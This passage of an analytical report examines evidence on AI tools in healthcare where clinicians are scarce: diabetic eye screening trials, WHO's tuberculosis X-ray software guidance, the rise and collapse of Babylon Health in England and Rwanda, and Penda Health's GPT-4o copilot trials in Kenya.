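The researchers had both a software result and a reference grade for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, with specificity adjusted for the extra high-risk patients they recruited midway. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which is clearly above the trial's 75% floor but does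 not show that the true figure is above 85%. Another 40 people had no complete reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Comparisons across studies are rough, but the software may well be better at this one task than the exam that patients were missing. An eye specialist also checks for other diseases. The software did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can point to macular degeneration. The trial also excluded anyone who reported blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight, so the evidence covers people who come for a routine check without these symptoms.

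### Whether patients reached a specialist

An exam does little good if nobody acts on the result. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, report a randomised trial called ACCESS at a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre for young people in Baltimore. They recruited 164 patients aged 8 to 21 who were due for an eye exam, nearly half of them on Medicaid. By chance, 81 got the software exam during the same visit. The other 83 got a referral to an eye specialist, a scripted talk about why the exam mattered and a handout on how to arrange it. All 81 in the software group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. (The researchers left out one patient who had joined another eye study.)

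The 100% was close to automatic because the patients had agreed to take part and were already in the clinic, although the software is meant to spare patients a second appointment. The follow-up after a positive result is more informative. The software reported disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. The other nine did not, although a coordinator had explained the result and the need for follow-up.

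Many of the 25 results were false alarms. A retina specialist reviewed all the pictures and put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 had disease. The FDA has not cleared the software for people under 22, and young retinas reflect more light, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. Specialists examined 18 patients in the referral group and found no disease. If disease was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the referral group had it, and none of them had been diagnosed six months later.

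We can apply the earlier break-even formula to these numbers. Suppose 22% of patients with disease would reach a specialist without the software. If the software catches 87% of cases and 64% of those patients follow up, about 56% reach a specialist, even if none of the patients it misses do. This is a clear gain, though the ACCESS trial did not measure treatment or eyesight.

The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Rwanda that tested whether people are more likely to go to a referral appointment if they get their screening result immediately. Of the 827 people screened, 275 needed a referral. Attendance was higher among those who got an immediate result from the software (51.5%) than among those who waited for a human grader (39.6%), but almost half of the first group still didn't go.

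Evidence from routine care is less certain because clinics were not randomly assigned to use the software. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared Johns Hopkins primary care clinics that adopted the software between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that did not. The clinics that adopted it served poorer patients. The share of their diabetic patients who had an annual eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5%, while the share at the other clinics stayed at about 40%. After adjustment, the rise was 7.6 percentage points larger at the clinics with the software. It was larger among Black patients (12.2 points) and patients on Medicaid (13.7 points), but patients who did not speak English gained only 2.8 points. Nearly all the patients lived in cities, so the study offers almost no evidence about rural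 areas. Huang and colleagues did not count how many patients with a positive result then saw a specialist.

By 2026 the maker reported that over 1,000 clinics used its system, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The maker also accepts legal liability for the result by contract, which the review calls exceptional. This is one answer to who is accountable when a patient is wrongly given the all-clear. Competitors now have autonomous systems too. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of one of them, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. The research team included staff of its maker.

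### WHO's tuberculosis recommendation

More than ten million people develop tuberculosis (TB) each year, and health authorities never hear about more than three million of them, according to Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in people who have no symptoms, but many places have nobody trained to read one. Computer-aided detection software gives each digital X-ray a score. Anyone whose X-ray scores above a chosen threshold gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium.

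The 2021 recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in groups that WHO thinks health services should screen. It is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence behind it as low certainty. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert panel reviewed three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. The evaluations used X-rays that the makers had not been able to use for development. The evaluators set each program to catch 90% of the people with laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. The specificity ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. It added that the human readers may have been more skilled than the general practitioners who often read X-rays where radiologists are scarce, so the comparison may understate the software's value. Other brands qualify only if an outside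 evaluation finds that they do no worse than the three reviewed products.

The recommendation leaves out children under 15, whose TB looks different on an X-ray, and it may not apply to TB outside the lungs. The panel had no data on whether the software could find other lung diseases. Some people in the recommended group may get less accurate results, as researchers have found with other chest X-ray software. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, warn of false alarms in people who have had TB before and of unusual X-rays in people with HIV.

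### Local thresholds and the confirmatory test

The evaluations also showed that the same software at the same threshold could be much more accurate in one place than in another. WHO therefore calls it essential for each programme to calibrate the threshold for its own population. Sung and colleagues show how much this calibration matters. In Uganda, they X-rayed 52,835 people in tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs, whether or not they felt ill, and tested the sputum of those with higher scores. The software gave scores from 0 to 1, and its maker recommended a threshold of 0.5.

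| Threshold | Share of people at or above it | Specificity | Sensitivity if 0.1% of people scoring below 0.1 have TB | Sensitivity if 0.3% of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 94.8% | 79.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | 16.9% | about 84% | 89.9% | 74.5% |

WHO's minimum target for a high-sensitivity screening test is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The maker's threshold fell short of the sensitivity target, and the lower threshold nearly met it but required three times as many sputum tests. The last two columns differ because the researchers did not test the 83% of participants who scored below 0.1 and had to assume how many of them had TB. The number of cases the software missed is therefore uncertain.

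Testing capacity also influences the choice of threshold. In a poor district of Manila, staff of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières first set the threshold so that the software referred 35% of people, as their radiologists had. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, reports that they then raised it twice to limit sputum tests. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of screened people found to have TB dropped from 4.9% to 4.2%. The drop could reflect missed cases or a change in who came for screening.

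The sputum test protects people from treatment they don't need. Between July 2025 and March 2026, a programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). The software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 completed the sputum test, and 877 had TB. If the programme had treated everyone flagged, it would have treated about 21 people for each confirmed case. Screening by symptoms alone would have missed many of the 877, since a national survey had found that more than 40% of people with confirmed TB did not report the usual symptoms.

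In June 2025 WHO named six TB-detection software products that met its standards after an independent evaluation. The announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), still excludes under-15s and calls for a confirmatory test before treatment. In March 2026 the head of the Global Fund, which finances TB programmes in poorer countries, said that AI screening was running in more than 22 countries the fund supports, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves behind* (2026). WHO now also recommends simpler confirmatory tests that small clinics can run, and tongue swabs for people who cannot cough up sputum. However, Nguyen and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether AI screening leads to more cures or fewer deaths.

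### How far this carries over to a patient with any symptom

The FDA and WHO could accept this software because it answered a single question, which made it possible to set a standard and check the answers against a reference test. WHO's draft requirements for TB software (2024) state that agreement studies without a reference standard "are not sufficient". Scarcity gave both authorities a reason to consider a substitute, but they did not lower their standards of evidence because of it. WHO compared the software with human readers, although many of the places it was advising had few or none.

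Neither program replaces a primary care visit. Clinics give the retinal exam to patients they already know have diabetes, and refer those who test positive to a specialist. When someone comes to a clinic with a cough and the TB software finds nothing, WHO expects staff to investigate other causes. WHO also considers missing TB in someone who sought care ethically different from missing it in someone a screening team approached. In a place with no clinic, a negative result from the TB software could falsely reassure someone who has pneumonia or lung cancer.

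A tool for any symptom would have to detect hundreds of illnesses, and its sensitivity would differ for each. The retinal trial needed at least 149 people with retinopathy to measure sensitivity precisely enough, and 900 patients were sufficient because retinopathy is common in diabetes. For a dangerous illness that affects one in 1,000 people with a headache, a trial of the same precision would need about 149,000 patients with headaches. Many illnesses also have no equivalent of the sputum test for tuberculosis, so doctors can confirm them only by watching what happens over the following weeks.

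A regulator could still apply part of this approach to a general tool by testing it on one question, such as whether the patient needs to see someone today, and setting the highest acceptable share of missed emergencies in advance. Researchers would have to follow up every patient for a few weeks, including those the tool had cleared. Alternatively, doctors could review the tool's decisions in stages, as Utah requires for an AI prescriber, but this only measures whether doctors agree with the tool unless someone also tracks what happens to the patients.

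The next step would be harder to provide for a patient with an unexplained symptom. A TB programme can bring sputum tests and drugs to a slum or a village, but this patient may need a scan, an operation or just another examination in a week, and a district without primary care is likely to be short of these as well.

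## Babylon in England and Rwanda, 2016 to 2023

Babylon Health, a London company, made the first large attempt to address a shortage of doctors with AI-supported primary care. It opened a service in Rwanda in 2016, joined with a National Health Service (NHS) surgery in west London in 2017, and collapsed in 2023. Babylon's software predates today's LLMs, so the episode is poor evidence of how well AI can diagnose, but it is better evidence of whom such a service attracts and what happens when its supplier fails.

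### What the software did and what the clinicians did

*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), by Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon, describes the company's symptom checker. The program used a probabilistic network that linked diseases to symptoms and risk factors. Medical experts drew the links and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. After every answer, the program asked whichever question would do most to confirm or rule out a likely disease. Its advice ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. It chose the advice with the least expected harm across the diseases the patient might have, with a penalty for excess caution. Fixed rules overrode this calculation for certain dangerous combinations of symptoms.

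In England, Babylon used its checker alongside doctors. Its London service, GP at Hand, let patients speak to a general practitioner (GP) by video or telephone at any hour, usually within two hours, according to *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, 2020). More than a hundred GPs, mostly working from home, wrote the prescriptions and referrals, and patients who needed an examination could travel to a clinic. Babylon's own documentation, *Babylon Triage Product Information* (2022), since republished by a later owner, eMed, states that the system "is not intended to be a replacement for a medical diagnosis".

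The Rwandan service, Babyl, was mostly telephone medicine. Patients booked with a short dial code or an app and spoke to a doctor or nurse. They then received a code by text message, which they could exchange for medicine at a pharmacy or use as a referral to a health facility. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots sorted patients by urgency before the appointment. It is unclear how much of the work the chatbots did. The company's list of places where people had used its symptom checker, repeated in Undark's investigation *Medical Advice From a Bot* (late 2019), does not include Rwanda. The staff of more than 600 included doctors, nurses and call centre agents, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). The company signed a ten-year partnership with the Rwandan government in March 2020.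 Members of the public community insurance scheme made up over 80% of its clients.

### The claim that the AI matched doctors

In June 2018, at an event in London, Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on sample questions from the exam that trainee GPs must pass. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, said the result brought closer a world "where no one is denied safe and accurate health advice" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

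The 81% came from 51 questions. Razzaki and colleagues gave the program 15 practice questions from the written paper, with all the facts supplied, and it named the right disease in 13 (87%). They also gave it 36 practice cases from the clinical skills exam, in which it had to ask for the facts, and it succeeded in 27 (75%). The average of the two percentages is 81%, while counting every question equally gives 78%. The program scored a point if the right disease was among its top three. The pass mark is the minimum a candidate needs, not a typical doctor's score, and the real exam tests many other skills. Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the result did not show the program could pass the whole exam.

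The main experiment was more careful. Independent doctors wrote 100 cases, each based on one disease that the program covered. The program did not cover skin conditions, pregnancy or children. GPs played the patients, and seven other GPs questioned them. The program was tested on every case, and each of the seven GPs on between 47 and 78. A senior doctor and two GPs employed by Babylon then each rated the lists of possible diseases without knowing whether a doctor or the program had produced them.

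| Measure | Average of the seven doctors | Babylon's program |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease was on the list | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| Share of listed diseases that were right | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Advice on urgency was safe | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| Advice was neither unsafe nor too cautious | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Independent judge found the list acceptable | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| First Babylon GP found it acceptable | 84.0% | 52.0% |
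| Second Babylon GP found it acceptable | 71.1% | 53.0% |

Razzaki and colleagues concluded that the program's accuracy was comparable to the doctors'. The first four rows support that, but all three raters preferred the doctors' lists, two of them by a wide margin.

Enrico Coiera, who directs a centre for health informatics in Sydney, also found that the doctor who saw the most cases did far worse than the others. In *Paper Review*, Coiera (2018) recalculated the averages without that doctor, and the humans then beat the program on every measure of diagnostic accuracy. Dropping the weakest doctor biases the comparison in the doctors' favour, but a result that depends on one person is fragile. Razzaki and colleagues had also not tested whether any of the differences could be due to chance. Coiera further objected that Babylon could leave out cases beyond its program's range, while the doctors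 could not skip the cases they were bad at.

*Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018) criticised the study in *The Lancet*. It concluded, as quoted in Undark, that the study gave no convincing evidence that the program could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that it might do significantly worse. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* reported that the paper also pointed out that doctors had entered the data. This is the most serious flaw for a service meant to reach people without a doctor, because a GP playing a patient already knows which symptoms to mention.

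In 2019, an anonymous NHS consultant entered details of a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea into Babylon's checker, which suggested depression or a panic attack. When the consultant changed only the sex to male, it raised possible heart problems and advised emergency care. One case can't establish the overall error rate, but the first response was false reassurance about an illness that can kill quickly. Babylon defended the checker's performance and stood by the 2018 study, while calling it preliminary. It said it was planning randomised trials, but nobody had completed one when Undark published its investigation.

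### Who joined GP at Hand

The practice grew from a few thousand patients in November 2017 to 74,358 in January 2020, according to the *Babylon GP at Hand update* (2020) from Hammersmith and Fulham's clinical commissioning group (CCG), the local NHS body that paid for care. The CCG and NHS England hired the research firm Ipsos MORI to evaluate the service independently, with Salisbury as academic adviser, and published the results in May 2019.

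The registered patients differed from those of an ordinary practice. Most (94%) were under 45, and 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% in an average English practice. Two-thirds lived in more affluent areas, and 84% had paid work. They had substantially fewer long-term conditions, except for asthma, than other people of the same age and sex.

The design of the service encouraged this. Patients needed a smartphone and had to leave their existing practice to join. Babylon suggested that people who needed frequent examinations, or who had trouble travelling to a clinic, should register elsewhere. NHS England's fact sheet *GP at Hand* described the service as helping people with "episodic, well defined needs". Digital services tend to select healthier patients in this way without turning anyone down. GP at Hand's patients already had the right to an NHS doctor, so their alternative was an ordinary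 visit after a wait. The London evidence is therefore barely relevant to people who have no care.

Despite being healthier, GP at Hand patients averaged an estimated 4.3 consultations a year, more than other people their age. In the evaluators' survey, 47% said they used GP at Hand more regularly than their old practice, and 8% said they used it less. The extra use may have come from needs the old practices had failed to meet, from demand that easy access created, or from both, and the evaluators could not tell which.

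Of the patients surveyed, 71% thought the care better than at their previous practice and 11% thought it worse, but the response rate was only 6%. Complaints centred on tasks that involved both the phone service and in-person care, such as urine samples, test results and hospital referrals. Ipsos MORI had no data on patients' symptoms, referrals or health outcomes, so its evaluation could not show whether diagnoses were right.

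The evaluation also does not suggest that AI helped scarce doctors see more patients. Babylon's GPs saw fewer patients in a four-hour shift than GPs in most ordinary practices. Salisbury and colleagues therefore thought Babylon might be offering quick appointments by spending more on doctors, which could also shorten waits at other practices. Many of the GPs had joined for the flexible hours and said they were happier. Babylon may have stopped some of them from leaving the profession, but every GP who moved from a busy surgery to GP at Hand left that surgery with one fewer doctor for its sicker patients.

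### What it did to other practices' money

The NHS pays a practice a yearly sum for each registered patient. The sum depends on the patient's age and sex and the health needs of the area, but not much on how ill the patient is. Practices therefore rely on payments for healthy patients to help cover the costs of sick ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a practice receives £100 a year for each of 1,000 patients in their thirties. A hundred of them are chronically ill and cost £370 each to look after, and the other 900 cost £70 each, so income and costs both come to £100,000. If 300 healthy patients leave for a smartphone service, the practice loses £30,000 in income but saves only £21,000 in costs, which leaves it £9,000 less to look after the same 100 chronically ill patients.

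Martin Roland, a health services researcher at Cambridge, warned in *General practice by smartphone* (2019) that GP at Hand risked destabilising care for the patients with the greatest needs. Salisbury and colleagues blamed the payment formula more than Babylon, and noted that patients who consult so often are not obviously cheap to serve. That may explain why Babylon's business was difficult, but the other practices still lost money. The evaluation did not settle how large the effect was.

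GP at Hand strained the finances of its host CCG, Hammersmith and Fulham. In spring 2019 the GP magazine Pulse reported that only 10% of the practice's roughly 47,000 patients lived in the area, and that the CCG faced a deficit of £31.8 million. NHS England arranged to give the CCG £21.6 million, according to FulhamSW6's *NHS England to Cover Cost of 'GP At Hand' Mobile App*. A minister said that NHS England did not believe the CCG had cut other services. NHS England then decided that a practice with more than 1,000 patients in another CCG's area should hold a separate contract there. It also chose to steer new digital-first practices towards areas short of doctors, where GP at Hand had never been required to set up.

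Registering people far from the surgery also made it harder to connect them to local preventive care. NHS England delayed the expansion to Birmingham until Babylon had a way to get its patients into local screening and immunisation programmes. In November 2019 NHS England blocked a move to Manchester because it thought the plan would put patients' safety "at serious risk".

### Reach and quality in Rwanda

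Babyl's situation was closer to the one the argument for substitution describes. Rwandans get most of their primary care from health centres, often a long walk away, and a call to Babyl could connect them to a doctor in the capital. The service reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities. By August 2020 it had enrolled 2 million people, about half of whom had used it. The EastAfrican reported 2023 totals of 2.4 million users and more than 3.5 million consultations, or about one and a half per registered user over several years.

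Between October 2022 and January 2023, Furere and colleagues held 20 focus groups with users, former users and people who had never used Babyl. They also interviewed 32 health workers and Babyl agents, the staff who helped people register. Users valued being able to see a doctor without losing a day's work, and rural users saved roughly $2 to $3 per avoided trip. Women often mentioned privacy, especially for reproductive health.

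The people with the most to gain had the most trouble registering. Every participant over 50 in the Rwandan study needed an agent's help to register, but only two of the seven rural health centres had an agent, compared with all five urban ones. Many older and less educated people had no smartphone. Some of the paper's percentages conflict with its own tables, and the researchers chose participants for variety, so the participants' accounts are more reliable than the exact figures. Those accounts match the pattern in London, where the people who were easiest to serve joined first.

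Babyl also covered only part of primary care, excluding children and long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Its patients still went to health centres for tests and medicines, which were sometimes out of stock, and staff there could not open its consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred," one health worker told the researchers.

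Furere and colleagues did not measure clinical outcomes. They mention an earlier assessment by the consultancy Dalberg, which covered access, equity, satisfaction and cost-effectiveness. The millions of consultations show that people wanted the service, but not how many patients with malaria or pneumonia the clinicians identified by telephone.

### The collapse

Babylon lost $221 million in 2022 on revenue of $1.1 billion. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, contracts with the American insurer Centene had brought in nearly half of that revenue, and in summer 2023 Centene's health plans declined to renew them. A rescue merger fell through in early August, and two US subsidiaries filed for liquidation within days. Rwandan villagers thus lost a service largely because of Centene's decision and a failed merger in which their government had no part.

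Furere and colleagues, by contrast, describe the closure as a halt for redesign and attribute it to problems such as unstable financing and poor integration with the health system. These problems were real, but the interviews ended about eight months before the closure, so the interviews cannot show that the problems caused it. The parent company's bankruptcy explains the timing better.

Patients in England noticed little change. eMed bought the UK business, and GP at Hand continued under a new name. It was an NHS practice with an ordinary contract, and it kept its records on a standard practice system under the usual rules. Any patient who disliked the new owner could register with another local surgery.

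In Rwanda, Babyl stopped operating around 7 September 2023, three and a half years into the ten-year partnership, according to a former employee quoted by allAfrica. The staff lost their jobs. The health ministry had been discussing a contingency plan with the company since early August. When the service stopped, however, the ministry could only repeat its advice to go to the nearest health facility. Neither allAfrica nor The EastAfrican reported who would keep the consultation records. Health centres had never had access to them, so patients returned to the centres without a record of what Babyl's clinicians had found.

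The health centres were still open, which limited the damage. At its peak Babyl handled up to 4,000 consultations a day, according to *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*. Spread evenly across the 510 facilities, that is about eight extra patients a day each, although people who had found the trip too hard before may have gone without care. Furere and colleagues criticise Babyl for running alongside the health centres instead of as part of them. This separation was bad for patients while the service ran, but it also meant that Rwanda had not come to depend on Babyl for the services it left out, such as care for childhood illness and diabetes.

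If the ministry had closed health centres or stopped hiring nurses because Babyl was covering the demand, the bankruptcy would have left many people with no care. Salisbury and colleagues had warned of this in 2020, urging the NHS to understand the costs of such services before they "become indispensable after having displaced other services".

Although Babyl later failed, for years it probably served its users better than a long journey or no consultation would have. But a ministry that buys such a service also has to pay for the clinics that would replace it if it fails, which reduces the savings that make the service attractive. Access to records would have cost much less, and health centre staff were asking for it while Babyl was still running.

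## AI advice for clinical officers in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, differs from Babylon in that its patients see a clinical officer in person, while an LLM checks the officer's notes during the visit. Researchers have studied this arrangement twice, and the second study is one of the first randomised trials of whether such a tool improves patients' health. Because the officer makes every decision, the studies are better evidence on improving poor care than on reaching people who have no care.

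### How AI Consult works

Penda opened in 2012 and now has 16 clinics, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. They are open 24 hours a day and have their own laboratories and pharmacies. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clinics receive over 1,000 visits a day. More than 100 clinical officers handle everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to consult.

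In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its electronic records and did other work to improve quality. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM that officers could consult by pressing a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. The current version, AI Consult, started in January 2025 and runs automatically.

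The officer types notes into the electronic record in fields such as the main complaint, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the officer clicks out of a completed field, the system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The instructions sent with the notes summarise Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer. Within about three seconds the model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

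The timing of the check matters a lot. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a typical success in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the software flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software picked up the warning sign, but someone had to be there to listen to his heart.

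### The 2025 study of 40,000 visits

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other officers, the software ran silently so that researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared about 40,000 visits across the two groups. (The reported total is 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) OpenAI paid for the study.

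To count errors, the researchers picked 5,666 visits at random and sent the notes to 108 doctors OpenAI had selected, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors did not know which officers had AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

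| | Reduction in errors with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | about 57% | about 49% |

Officers with AI still made a treatment error in about half of their visits by this demanding standard. When two of the doctors scored the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance (kappa scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the doctors did not know which visits involved AI, their disagreement would tend to hide a difference, so the reductions are probably real.

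Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping, because the doctors based their scores on notes and never saw patients. An officer who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer would score badly, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more down.

The software also did little until Penda's managers pushed officers to use it. In the first month, officers left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, whether they could see the alerts or the software only recorded them silently. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were small enough to be chance. Penda then coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. A clinic that installed the software without this effort might gain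 very little.

The colours partly matched the doctors' judgement. The doctors found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% where it was green, so a green result could falsely reassure an officer about one time in five.

In follow-up calls eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the comparison group, and Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

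### The randomised trial

From 22 April to 16 July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial at all 16 clinics, designed to measure patients' outcomes. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients, excluding emergencies and routine check-ups.

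Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them after 3 and 14 days knew which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which officers had AI.

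Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failures. The interval corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

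The raw rates slightly favour the officers without AI, but the adjusted ratio favours those with it, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues assigned officers at random, but not separately within each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there can look worse overall even if it does better within each clinic.

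| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted ratio in effect compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, whatever software they use.

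The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model, and the evidence for it is weak. NPR described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the AI group had eight more failures than the other group. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Those losses are small compared with the 9,691 patients, but not compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

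### Notes, alerts and prescriptions

The same six physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in 28.4%. Leaving the decision to the officer protected patients from the occasional bad alert, but it also meant officers often failed to use good advice. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make officers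 follow it.

Prescribing hardly changed. Of the patients with a fever, 79% got antibiotics without AI and 76% with it, and the physicians found no difference in how often antibiotic use was correct. Results for malaria drugs, high blood pressure and child malnutrition were similar.

Officers with AI classed 50% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have helped officers recognise that some adults already had diabetes. However, officers diagnosed diabetes in almost the same number of people in each group, 32 with AI and 33 without, which does not support this explanation unless the figures exclude earlier diagnoses. The difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for this. In both groups, only 5 to 6% of the people at risk got a diabetes test.

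GPT-4o cost 4 US cents per patient, not including the electronic records or the managers' time. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI, which more than covers the 4 cents.

Agweyu and colleagues also worry that officers who rely on the software for years will lose skills. In the 2025 study, the share of visits where the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI and did not fall among the others. These officers may have learned to practise better, or just what to write to avoid an alert.

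### Why better decisions may not show up as better outcomes

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change few outcomes, mainly because many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without treatment.

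The two Penda studies together suggest that few treatment errors lead to treatment failure. By the standard of the 2025 study, about 570 in 1,000 patients seen without AI received treatment that contained an error, but in the trial only about 20 in 1,000 had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. AI Consult avoided about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so we might expect it to prevent two or three failures per 1,000. In a trial with about 4,700 patients per group, that is a difference of about 12 failures, and a difference that size often arises by chance. The tool would prevent more failures if it is especially good at catching dangerous errors.

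The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. By the same method, roughly 40,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure, over 100,000, for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital stays and deaths. The trial recorded 14 of these events in the AI group and 17 in the other. After consulting the other parties involved, the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

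Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. But officers with AI did not find and treat more of these patients, so a longer trial could not have revealed these benefits either. The notes may also have improved more than the care did, which would also explain why the physicians rated treatment plans more highly although prescribing barely changed.

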